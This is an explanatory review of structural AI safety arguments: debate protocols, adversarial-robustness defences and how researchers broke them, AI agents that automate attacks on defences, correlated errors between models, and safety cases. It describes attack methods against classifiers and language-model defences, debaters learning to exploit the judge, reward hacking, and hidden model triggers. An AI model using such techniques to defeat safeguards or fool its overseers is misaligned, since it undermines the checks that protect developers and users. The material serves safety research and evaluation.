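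The debaters were also not playing optimally. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory applies only after models have been trained to win debates, whereas theirs were only prompted to debate. The models' earlier training for honesty may also have made them poor liars. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. Wells and colleagues found that accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method based on AI feedback.

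### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to remove the need for unlimited computing power. Their paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describes debates that an honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long to produce, even when the version an AI could check is short.

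*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead allows Bob to be uncertain. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains points if Bob is wrong in that direction and loses them if he is wrong in the other. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

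Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, and adds that exactly one is false, so the main claim fails. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Obfuscation therefore earns Alice nothing, and Bob never has to find the error.

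However, a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument by doubting every step slightly. The theorem needs a new assumption, *stability*, to guarantee that an honest Alice can still win. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed and preferably small number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right, a 0.1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

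Without stability, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still cannot win on average. The method therefore errs towards rejecting true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones but makes the method less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to hold where many pieces of evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science. It may not hold for the physics problems that first exposed obfuscation. Barnes and Christiano found that even honest arguments about these problems could be long, and that an error in any step could undermine the whole argument.

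The guarantee also has practical limits. The bound on Bob's computation grows by a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Training may need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. That is about a million debates when ρ = 4 and there are ten rounds.

The first version of the main theorem was also wrong, because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run its procedure for constructing Bob, because every step requires the true answers. Developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find a good enough Bob, and the proof does not show that training will find one. This matters for any safety case built on debate training, such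 as the one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025).

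## Why did reviewers accept these arguments, and who found the failures?

In most of the cases so far, people other than the designers found the failure. The best records of how this happens come from research on adversarial examples. Researchers test their own defence by attacking it and report how accurate the model remained, and reviewers then judge the paper. Any further test usually comes from another research group after publication, and a few people have done much of this work. Nicholas Carlini, for example, co-wrote the tests of ten detectors in 2017, nine conference papers in 2018, thirteen defences in 2020 and twelve language-model defences in 2025.

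### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack that fools a model within the stated limits refutes the claim that the model is robust. When an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may be too weak.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested a defence that combined several networks, trained to differ in the probabilities they gave to wrong labels. Its developers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when no pixel value could change by more than 0.01, but several of their attacks took only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. More steps made no difference, so a tester could easily have stopped at 10%. But repeating the attack from new starting points lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different type of attack eventually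 lowered it to zero.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence to a theorem and its authors' tests to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false, but critics of a defence have had to produce adversarial examples before others would accept that it had failed. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that researchers should assume a defence is not robust until its authors provide convincing evidence that it is.

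### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Defences kept failing even as testing improved. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then tested thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences and found all of them substantially less robust than claimed. Their attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those the defences' own authors had tried. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams replied and confirmed the results.

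One of the thirteen, *k-Winners-Take-All*, was designed to hide its gradients. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, the values (3, 2, 1.99, 0.5) become (3, 2, 0, 0). Raising the third value by 0.02 changes the result to (3, 0, 2.01, 0). The output therefore jumps after tiny changes to the image, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the points around it.

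Its developers claimed that this defence, combined with adversarial training, had 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. They had tested it with adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack that does not use the model's own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the slope over 20,000 small random changes to the image at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone. The 2018 study had found the same inference gap in other defences that hid their gradients.

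Another defence relied on redundancy. It gave each label a string of bits, trained a separate network to predict each bit, and chose the label whose string was closest to the predictions. Suppose "cat" is 000000 and "dog" is 111000. If one network misreads an image of a cat and the result is 100000, the closest label is still "cat". An attacker would have to fool several networks at once, and the authors hoped to prevent this by training each network on a slightly different task.

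The authors reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% with a limit of 0.5, which is impossible against a competent attacker. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that limit can turn every image the same shade of grey, leaving the model to guess among the ten classes. The authors took the falling accuracy in the same graph as evidence that they had not masked the gradients.

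A series of exponentials and logarithms at the end of the calculation made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps from the attack and changed its loss, and accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they tried each wrong label in turn from several starting points. The networks could be wrong together, so the redundancy argument failed for the same reason Butler and Finelli doubted it for ordinary software.

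A careful reviewer could have noticed the impossible figure, but other flaws were harder to see. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one of the thirteen defenses to withstand their attacks, because it was simple and its developers had tested it sensibly. It used adversarially trained detectors to reject suspicious images. In their own test, the developers had wasted effort on fooling detectors that did not affect the outcome. An attack that targeted only the relevant detectors cut accuracy from 55% to 37% for one version and from 30% to 11% for another.

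### One standard test for fifty models

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expertise. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench now uses. It adjusts its own step size and needs no tuning for each model. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

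Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For the 49 models that made no random choices, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. In the worst case, a claimed accuracy of 64.25% fell to zero. Most of the adversarially trained models lost only a few points.

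Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and it does not find every weakness. k-Winners-Take-All kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 0.16% under an attack designed for that defence. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many detectors. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

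### Sabre and the missing gradient

In 2024, IEEE S&P, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted a defence called Sabre. It filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier, and its authors claimed it was three times as robust as the best existing defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced Sabre's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero by changing one line of the authors' test code.

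The authors had described the filter as fully differentiable, so an attacker could follow its gradient. But their test code used BPDA, which replaces a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth substitute. The attack failed because the substitute was much less useful than the real gradient, so Carlini removed the substitute.

Sabre's authors acknowledged the result and then released three more versions of the code:

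1. The second version added a rounding step that the paper had not mentioned. Its gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini replaced that gradient with BPDA, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, using a model that Carlini had trained with the authors' code.
2. The third version rounded the image in a different place, which made the gradient zero. Carlini ignored the rounding while searching for adversarial examples and put it back for the final test. Accuracy was again zero.
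3. The fourth version had no rounding. Following the gradient made the model more accurate, so Carlini added a minus sign to step the other way, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The authors replied that by "adaptive attacks" they had meant choosing the most suitable existing attack for each image, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They accepted that a limit of 0.5 should in theory defeat any model, but said no particular attack was guaranteed to find the necessary changes. This is true, but it means their figures measured the weakness of the attacks. That leaves the much narrower claim that Sabre resists the attacks in the paper, and a real attacker would try others.

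The Sabre paper contained two warning signs. On a speech task, Sabre was 83.57% accurate on ordinary recordings but 95.40% accurate under one attack, although attacks should make a model less accurate. It was also 92.66% accurate against attacks with a limit of 0.5. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a published checklist and images of the paper. Sabre's authors objected that language models make factual errors and should not judge research, but Carlini had checked both points by hand.

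### Checklists and planted weaknesses

The 2018 study of hidden gradients listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the model's internals work better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the change do not always succeed.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

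The study warned that its list of five signs might not cover every case, but authors began to treat the absence of all five as evidence that their defence did not hide its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network, hides its gradients but shows none of the five signs.

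The defense added random noise to an adversarially trained network. Its evaluation used 100 ImageNet classes and let the attack change each pixel value by at most 4/255. Under a standard attack, the network was 50.94% accurate without the noise and appeared to reach 60.60% with it. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network easier to fool. Passing a checklist is weak evidence that a test was good, although a checklist can expose a bad test.

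Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack instead. They modify the defended model so that it certainly has an adversarial example, and check whether the authors' attack finds it. For each image, they proceed as follows:

1. They keep the whole network except its last layer.
2. They create slightly changed copies of the image, some well inside the limit ε and some exactly at the limit.
3. They train a new last layer to label the first group 0 and the second group 1, and skip the image if it cannot separate them perfectly.
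4. They run the authors' original attack on the new model.

The original image has the label 0, so every copy at the limit is an adversarial example. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find.

For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attack failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. The stronger attacks passed the test, so the test distinguishes good attacks from bad ones fairly well. An attack that passes may still miss weaknesses harder to find than the planted ones, and unusual defences may need their own version of the test. SoundnessBench applies the same idea to verifiers.

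### Can AI agents do the breaking?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives the code of a defence and must produce adversarial examples that defeat it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* by searching almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint site over ten years. They narrowed these to 211 varied defences with public code, but could run the code for only 46 papers. Most of the rest still would not run after a few hours' work because of outdated software or missing instructions, which is not evidence that the papers were wrong. The 46 papers provided 51 implementations, to which the team added 24 defences that experts had rewritten as exercises with easy-to-read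 code.

In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these results:

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises were also based on real defences, so much of the gap probably comes from the code. In the earlier version of the paper, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and calculated gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. No model in that version of the paper broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. An agent may therefore fail to break a defence only because the defence's code is hard to run.

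These results contradict the 2020 statement if "automated" includes agents that read the code and write their own attacks. Tramèr and colleagues meant tools such as AutoAttack, which run the same attacks on every defence, and they were right about those. But people still helped the 2025 agents by dividing the task into four steps, and general-purpose coding agents without this help broke none of the defences.

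Later agents needed less help designing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with more than 30 known methods for attacking language models and developed new ones that beat them all. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence. In the prompt-injection tests by Ma and colleagues, five defences almost completely stopped a fixed attack, but all except Progent did worse against the automated one.

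Automated testing may matter more for language models than for image classifiers, because good tests are harder to run by hand. Nasr and colleagues note that gradient attacks that take little compute work very well on image classifiers, while existing automated attacks on language models were slow and did worse than skilled people. They also judge that adaptive testing of language-model defences was "strictly worse" than the testing of image defences a decade earlier.

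### Why did weak tests pass review?

The best-supported explanation is that authors and reviewers had no reliable way to tell a strong attack from a weak one. Nearly all the authors in the 2020 study had tried to attack their own defences adaptively, so most had not ignored the problem. The planted weaknesses are direct evidence for this explanation, because most of the original attacks failed to find an adversarial example that was known to exist. Zimmermann and colleagues add that flaws in a test are hard to spot without studying the code.

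There is also some evidence that reviewers accepted these arguments because testing the defences was too much work. Specialists could not check most of the 211 defences by running them, even after several hours, so reviewers could hardly have done so. Some defences also need a lot of computation. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that training one adversarially would take about ten years of processor time. But the work involved cannot explain every case, because the code for all thirteen defences in their study was available, and the impossible figures for Sabre and the error-correcting defence were in the papers.

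Publication incentives are a plausible reason that reviewers accepted these arguments, but the evidence is mostly opinion. Carlini thinks that claims of near-perfect robustness tempt reviewers more than small improvements do, but does not compare accepted and rejected papers, which would be needed to test this. The evidence about attackers' incentives is somewhat better. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, and attack papers tend to cover eight or more at once. A weak defence may therefore go untested until someone collects enough similar ones for a paper.

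The idea that an appealing mechanism or an impressive theory persuaded reviewers is also conjecture. One of the thirteen papers from 2020 contained many proofs that, according to Tramèr and colleagues, had little to do with the defence. The defence's accuracy fell below 0.5%. This case fits the explanation, but nobody tested whether the proofs influenced the reviewers.

### Attackers choose their targets

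Researchers have a reason to attack defences they expect to break, because failed attacks are harder to publish. The failure rate in such studies can therefore be much higher than the rate among all defences. The studies above chose their targets in different ways.

| Study | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea | All 13 well below their claims |
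| Croce and Hein | 49 models without random choices, mostly shared by their authors | 13 lost more than 10 points |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 13 published defences, at least 9 already broken | 11 had used too weak an attack |
| Carlini and colleagues | 51 implementations that could be made to run | 37% broken by AI agents |

Tramèr and colleagues reduced selection bias by choosing their targets before attacking them and reporting every result. But they wanted defences with varied and instructive ideas, and included only one from any group they expected to fail in the same way. This left out most variants of adversarial training, the one approach that had held up well. Carlini picked Sabre after seeing clear signs of a flawed test, so that case shows what reviewers can miss but not how often they miss it.

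Croce and Hein's sample is the closest to a broad survey, and about a quarter of its claims were too high by more than 10 points. The share could be higher among defences in general, because AutoAttack misses some weaknesses and several authors did not reply or could not supply a model. Zimmermann and colleagues write that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences have held up. Carlini and colleagues count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later studies showed to be ineffective, so most of the others have no published attack that settles whether they work.

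## How much weight should a structural argument carry in a safety case?

Counts of past failures are a poor guide to whether a new structural argument will fail, because researchers choose to attack the arguments they expect to break. An assessor still has to decide how much a design or proof lowers the risk. Probability theory shows which numbers matter most to that decision, but it cannot supply their values.

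### The chance that the argument is wrong

An engineer who calculates a one-in-a-million risk of an accident has assumed that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the possibility that it is wrong. If X is the accident, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is unsound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in the engineer's argument, and thinks an accident would have a 10% chance if the argument were unsound. These inputs are only illustrative. The risk is then

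0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. If the engineer refined the calculation and got one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a thousand.

Ord and colleagues use the retraction rate of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often arguments are flawed. They cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a minimum.

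They also describe a flawed argument that people relied on for years. Physicists had calculated the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, would create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They based the calculation on similar collisions that cosmic rays cause in space, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the accelerator had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to consider the question if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger.

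Ord and colleagues split P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, into the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model, so the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A machine-checked proof mainly raises confidence that the calculations are correct. An assessor who was 95% confident in the model before seeing the proof has no reason to be more confident in it afterwards.

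The chance of an accident if the argument is unsound, P(X | ¬A), depends partly on whether anyone is trying to cause one. A flawed safety report did not make the accelerator more dangerous. But attackers can exploit a flaw in the argument for an image classifier's security, and several of the defences that hid their gradients fell to 0% accuracy once someone looked for a way around them. For a system that people will attack, 10% is probably too low an estimate of P(X | ¬A). If harm is almost certain when the argument is unsound, 99% confidence in the argument still leaves a risk of about one in a hundred.

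Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument can overstate a risk, but when the claimed risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the formula to their own paper. In their example, the formula raises a claimed risk of one in a billion to about one in a million. A reader who gives their reasoning only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

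### What does a passed test add?

Passing a test makes an argument more credible only if an unsound argument would probably have failed. Let p be the assessor's confidence before the test, and let d be the test's power, the chance that it exposes an unsound argument. If a sound argument always passes, confidence after a pass should be

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose 250 of 1,000 arguments are sound, so p = 0.25. A test with d = 0.9 exposes 675 of the 750 unsound ones. The other 75 pass along with the 250 sound ones, so 77% of the arguments that pass are sound. If d = 0.2, 600 unsound arguments pass, so passing the test raises confidence by only four percentage points, from 25% to 29%.

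The table adds the risk that remains if an unsound argument means a 10% chance of an accident. All the inputs are again illustrative.

| Power of the test | Confidence after a pass | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 25% | 7.5% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 7.1% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.03% |

Developers seldom know how likely a test is to find a weakness, but they can estimate this by planting weaknesses and checking whether the test finds them, as Zimmermann and colleagues did. Most of the attacks they checked were too weak to find the planted weaknesses, so surviving one of those attacks was little evidence of robustness.

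More tests help only if they catch different mistakes. If two tests each caught 90% of unsound arguments and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred, and passing both would raise confidence to 97%. If both missed the same arguments, confidence would stay at 77%.

The formula also assumes that tests never reject sound arguments. Dropping that assumption has little effect on confidence after a pass. If faulty tests rejected one sound argument in ten, that confidence would be 75% instead of 77%.

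### When can an assessor multiply two small risks?

Many safety cases rely on a second safeguard in case the main one fails. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail no more than one in every thousand times the reactor needed to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

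If each system failed on one demand in a thousand, it would be tempting to multiply the two rates and claim one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why this is usually wrong. Some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each system fails on a random 10% of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in a thousand, but both fail on

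0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product of the two rates. In general, the chance that both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are the two systems' chances of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when both find the same demands hard.

Littlewood and Rushby found two other numbers that an assessor may multiply. One is p_A, the chance that system A fails on a random demand. The other is q_B, the chance that system B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail, but it cannot make B more likely to be imperfect, because that is a fixed fact about B. If these numbers are known, then

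P(system fails) ≤ p_A × q_B

If p_A is one in a thousand and q_B is one in a hundred, the limit is one in 100,000. This is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The result gives structural arguments a clear role. Testing alone cannot show that a system will never fail, but a simple design and a proof can make it plausible. Littlewood and Rushby warn that a system with a valid proof may still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. If a test of B reveals even one failure, developers can no longer claim that B is perfect and have to replace it entirely.

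In practice, assessors have to estimate p_A and q_B, and the same doubt can affect both. If A fails during testing, they may wonder whether its designers misunderstood the requirements, and B's designers may have worked from the same requirements. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term C, which gives approximately

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × q_B

With C at one in 100,000 and the same two numbers as before, the limit is two in 100,000. Reducing p_A and q_B to one in 10,000 each would make their product one in 100 million, but the limit would still be about one in 100,000. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however good the argument looks.

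An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005 shows what C has to cover. Two engines stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one that had the better health rating, but a fault stopped that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer suppressed its alarms unless both control computers had failed. The backup failed because its designers had relied on the same mistaken idea of a healthy computer. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

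Littlewood and Rushby also report a method that does not require the assessor's beliefs about p_A and q_B to be independent. They summarize it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that q_B is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below one in a hundred million.

An AI developer could pair a language model with a small piece of ordinary code in the same way, but only if the code guards the property that matters. The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested blocks exact copies of a secret but lets reworded ones through. If the goal is to keep the secret, the filter is certainly imperfect, so q_B is 1 and the filter earns no credit in the formula. Attackers also do not send random demands. If they can make the model fail almost every time, p_A is close to 1 and the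 claim depends almost entirely on the code.

### Programs that failed together

Some engineers had hoped that programmers working separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing them. Each program used radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment, which then ran every program on a million more.

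Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs failed independently, with failure rates p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that all of them succeed on a given test would be (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that two or more fail together would be 1 minus that product, minus the chance that exactly one fails. For the observed failure rates, this gives about 126 tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

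Several programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one way three points can lie on a straight line. In the early analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain them. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system built from several versions may be less reliable than one would predict by assuming the versions fail independently, not that extra versions are useless. They also warned that the result might not extend to other applications.

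In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is sometimes enough.

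Ron and colleagues then took every group of three programs and used the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that the approach is useful. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and any group containing two of those is always right. Such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 that had no failures. Voting helped most against unusual mistakes. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times, but voting could not remove those 419 failures, which many groups shared.

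### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

The same question arises when developers use several language models to check each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Errors matched more often between more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on each other.

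They also used one model's answers to mark the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. A developer who uses a stronger model to measure a weaker one's error rate will therefore tend to underestimate that rate.

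Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

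These results count against the suggestion by Dalrymple and colleagues that several models could screen for malicious inputs and that their failure rates would multiply. Suppose two screens each miss 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss one attack in 10,000. If the second misses half of what gets past the first, both miss one in 200, which is 50 times as many. The published results do not show which figure is closer for real screens, because they come from exam questions and forecasts. Agreement on wrong answers also does not measure how often two models are wrong at once. To measure that for real screens, a developer would have to run both on the same attacks and count the attacks that both miss.

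### Safety cases for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how an AI developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The estimated probability over a stated period has to be below a threshold, such as 0.1%. The engineer's system from the start of this section would narrowly fail this test. Its claimed risk is one in a million, but allowing for a 1% chance that the argument is unsound brings the total to 0.1001%.

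Their framework has six steps:

1. Define the whole system and where it will operate.
2. List the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model.
4. Divide the system into parts.
5. Assess the risk from each part alone.
6. Assess the risk from the parts acting together.

The last step would have mattered for the agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. Each agent had the protection its designers intended, but the agents as a group still leaked private data.

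Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted to behave well, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Arguments from isolation belong to the second type. Even the first type, which rests on tests, depends on how powerful those tests are. Developers train the model on tasks that stand in for dangerous ones and see whether it can do them. The model's failure is evidence that it lacks the ability only if the training would have brought the ability out and the testers are nearly as resourceful as the people who might misuse the model.

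Clymer and colleagues also rated 16 example arguments for practicality, maximum strength and usefulness with very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. Monitoring, test environments and the use of a model's written reasoning ranked highest. The rating for written reasoning now looks too high, because the models in Young's later experiments often did not mention hints that had changed their answers.

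An assessor's confidence in an argument can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification. Changing the prompts or the tools a model can use may also alter its behaviour. Their templates therefore link each claim to its evidence, so that developers can see which claims to recheck after a change. This makes an argument easier to keep current, but it doesn't show whether the original reasoning was sound.

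Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, have a more basic criticism. They argue that most safety cases for advanced AI try to justify a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries build the case throughout development and use it to change the design. They also found a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two, so there is no A in the formula to assess.

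Recording decisions from the start should help an assessor find missing premises, since the people who made each assumption can still explain it. But a well-documented argument can be wrong, as the argument for defensive distillation was.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a recommendation by Clymer and colleagues that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They note that industry authorities, including the British Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This corrects the history fairly, but it does not show that arguing the opposite side is a bad idea. People other than the designers found most of the failures described in earlier sections. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that one team assess a risk while another tries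 to demonstrate it, with the two teams repeatedly criticising each other's work.

Without that opposition, a safety case may only confirm what the people preparing it already believe, which safety engineers call "paper safety". The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had started with p close to 1, and people who expect to find nothing also tend to search less carefully, which lowers d. Their failure to find the danger was therefore weak evidence that it did not exist.

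### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want safety cases to rest mainly on proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*. It needs a specification of acceptable effects, a verifier, and a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

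The case against relying on tests alone is strong. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Someone could also build into a model a hidden trigger that testers have almost no chance of finding unless they know what to look for.

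The proposal moves much of the difficulty into the world model and the specification. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters for safety. To prove that a system never harms anyone, developers would also need formal definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest using several world models and specifications, and overestimating the possible effects where the truth is uncertain. This would help if one model were wrong in a way that another was not. But Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed. The guarantee is still a value for P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound, and an assessor also has to estimate P(A), the probability that it is sound.

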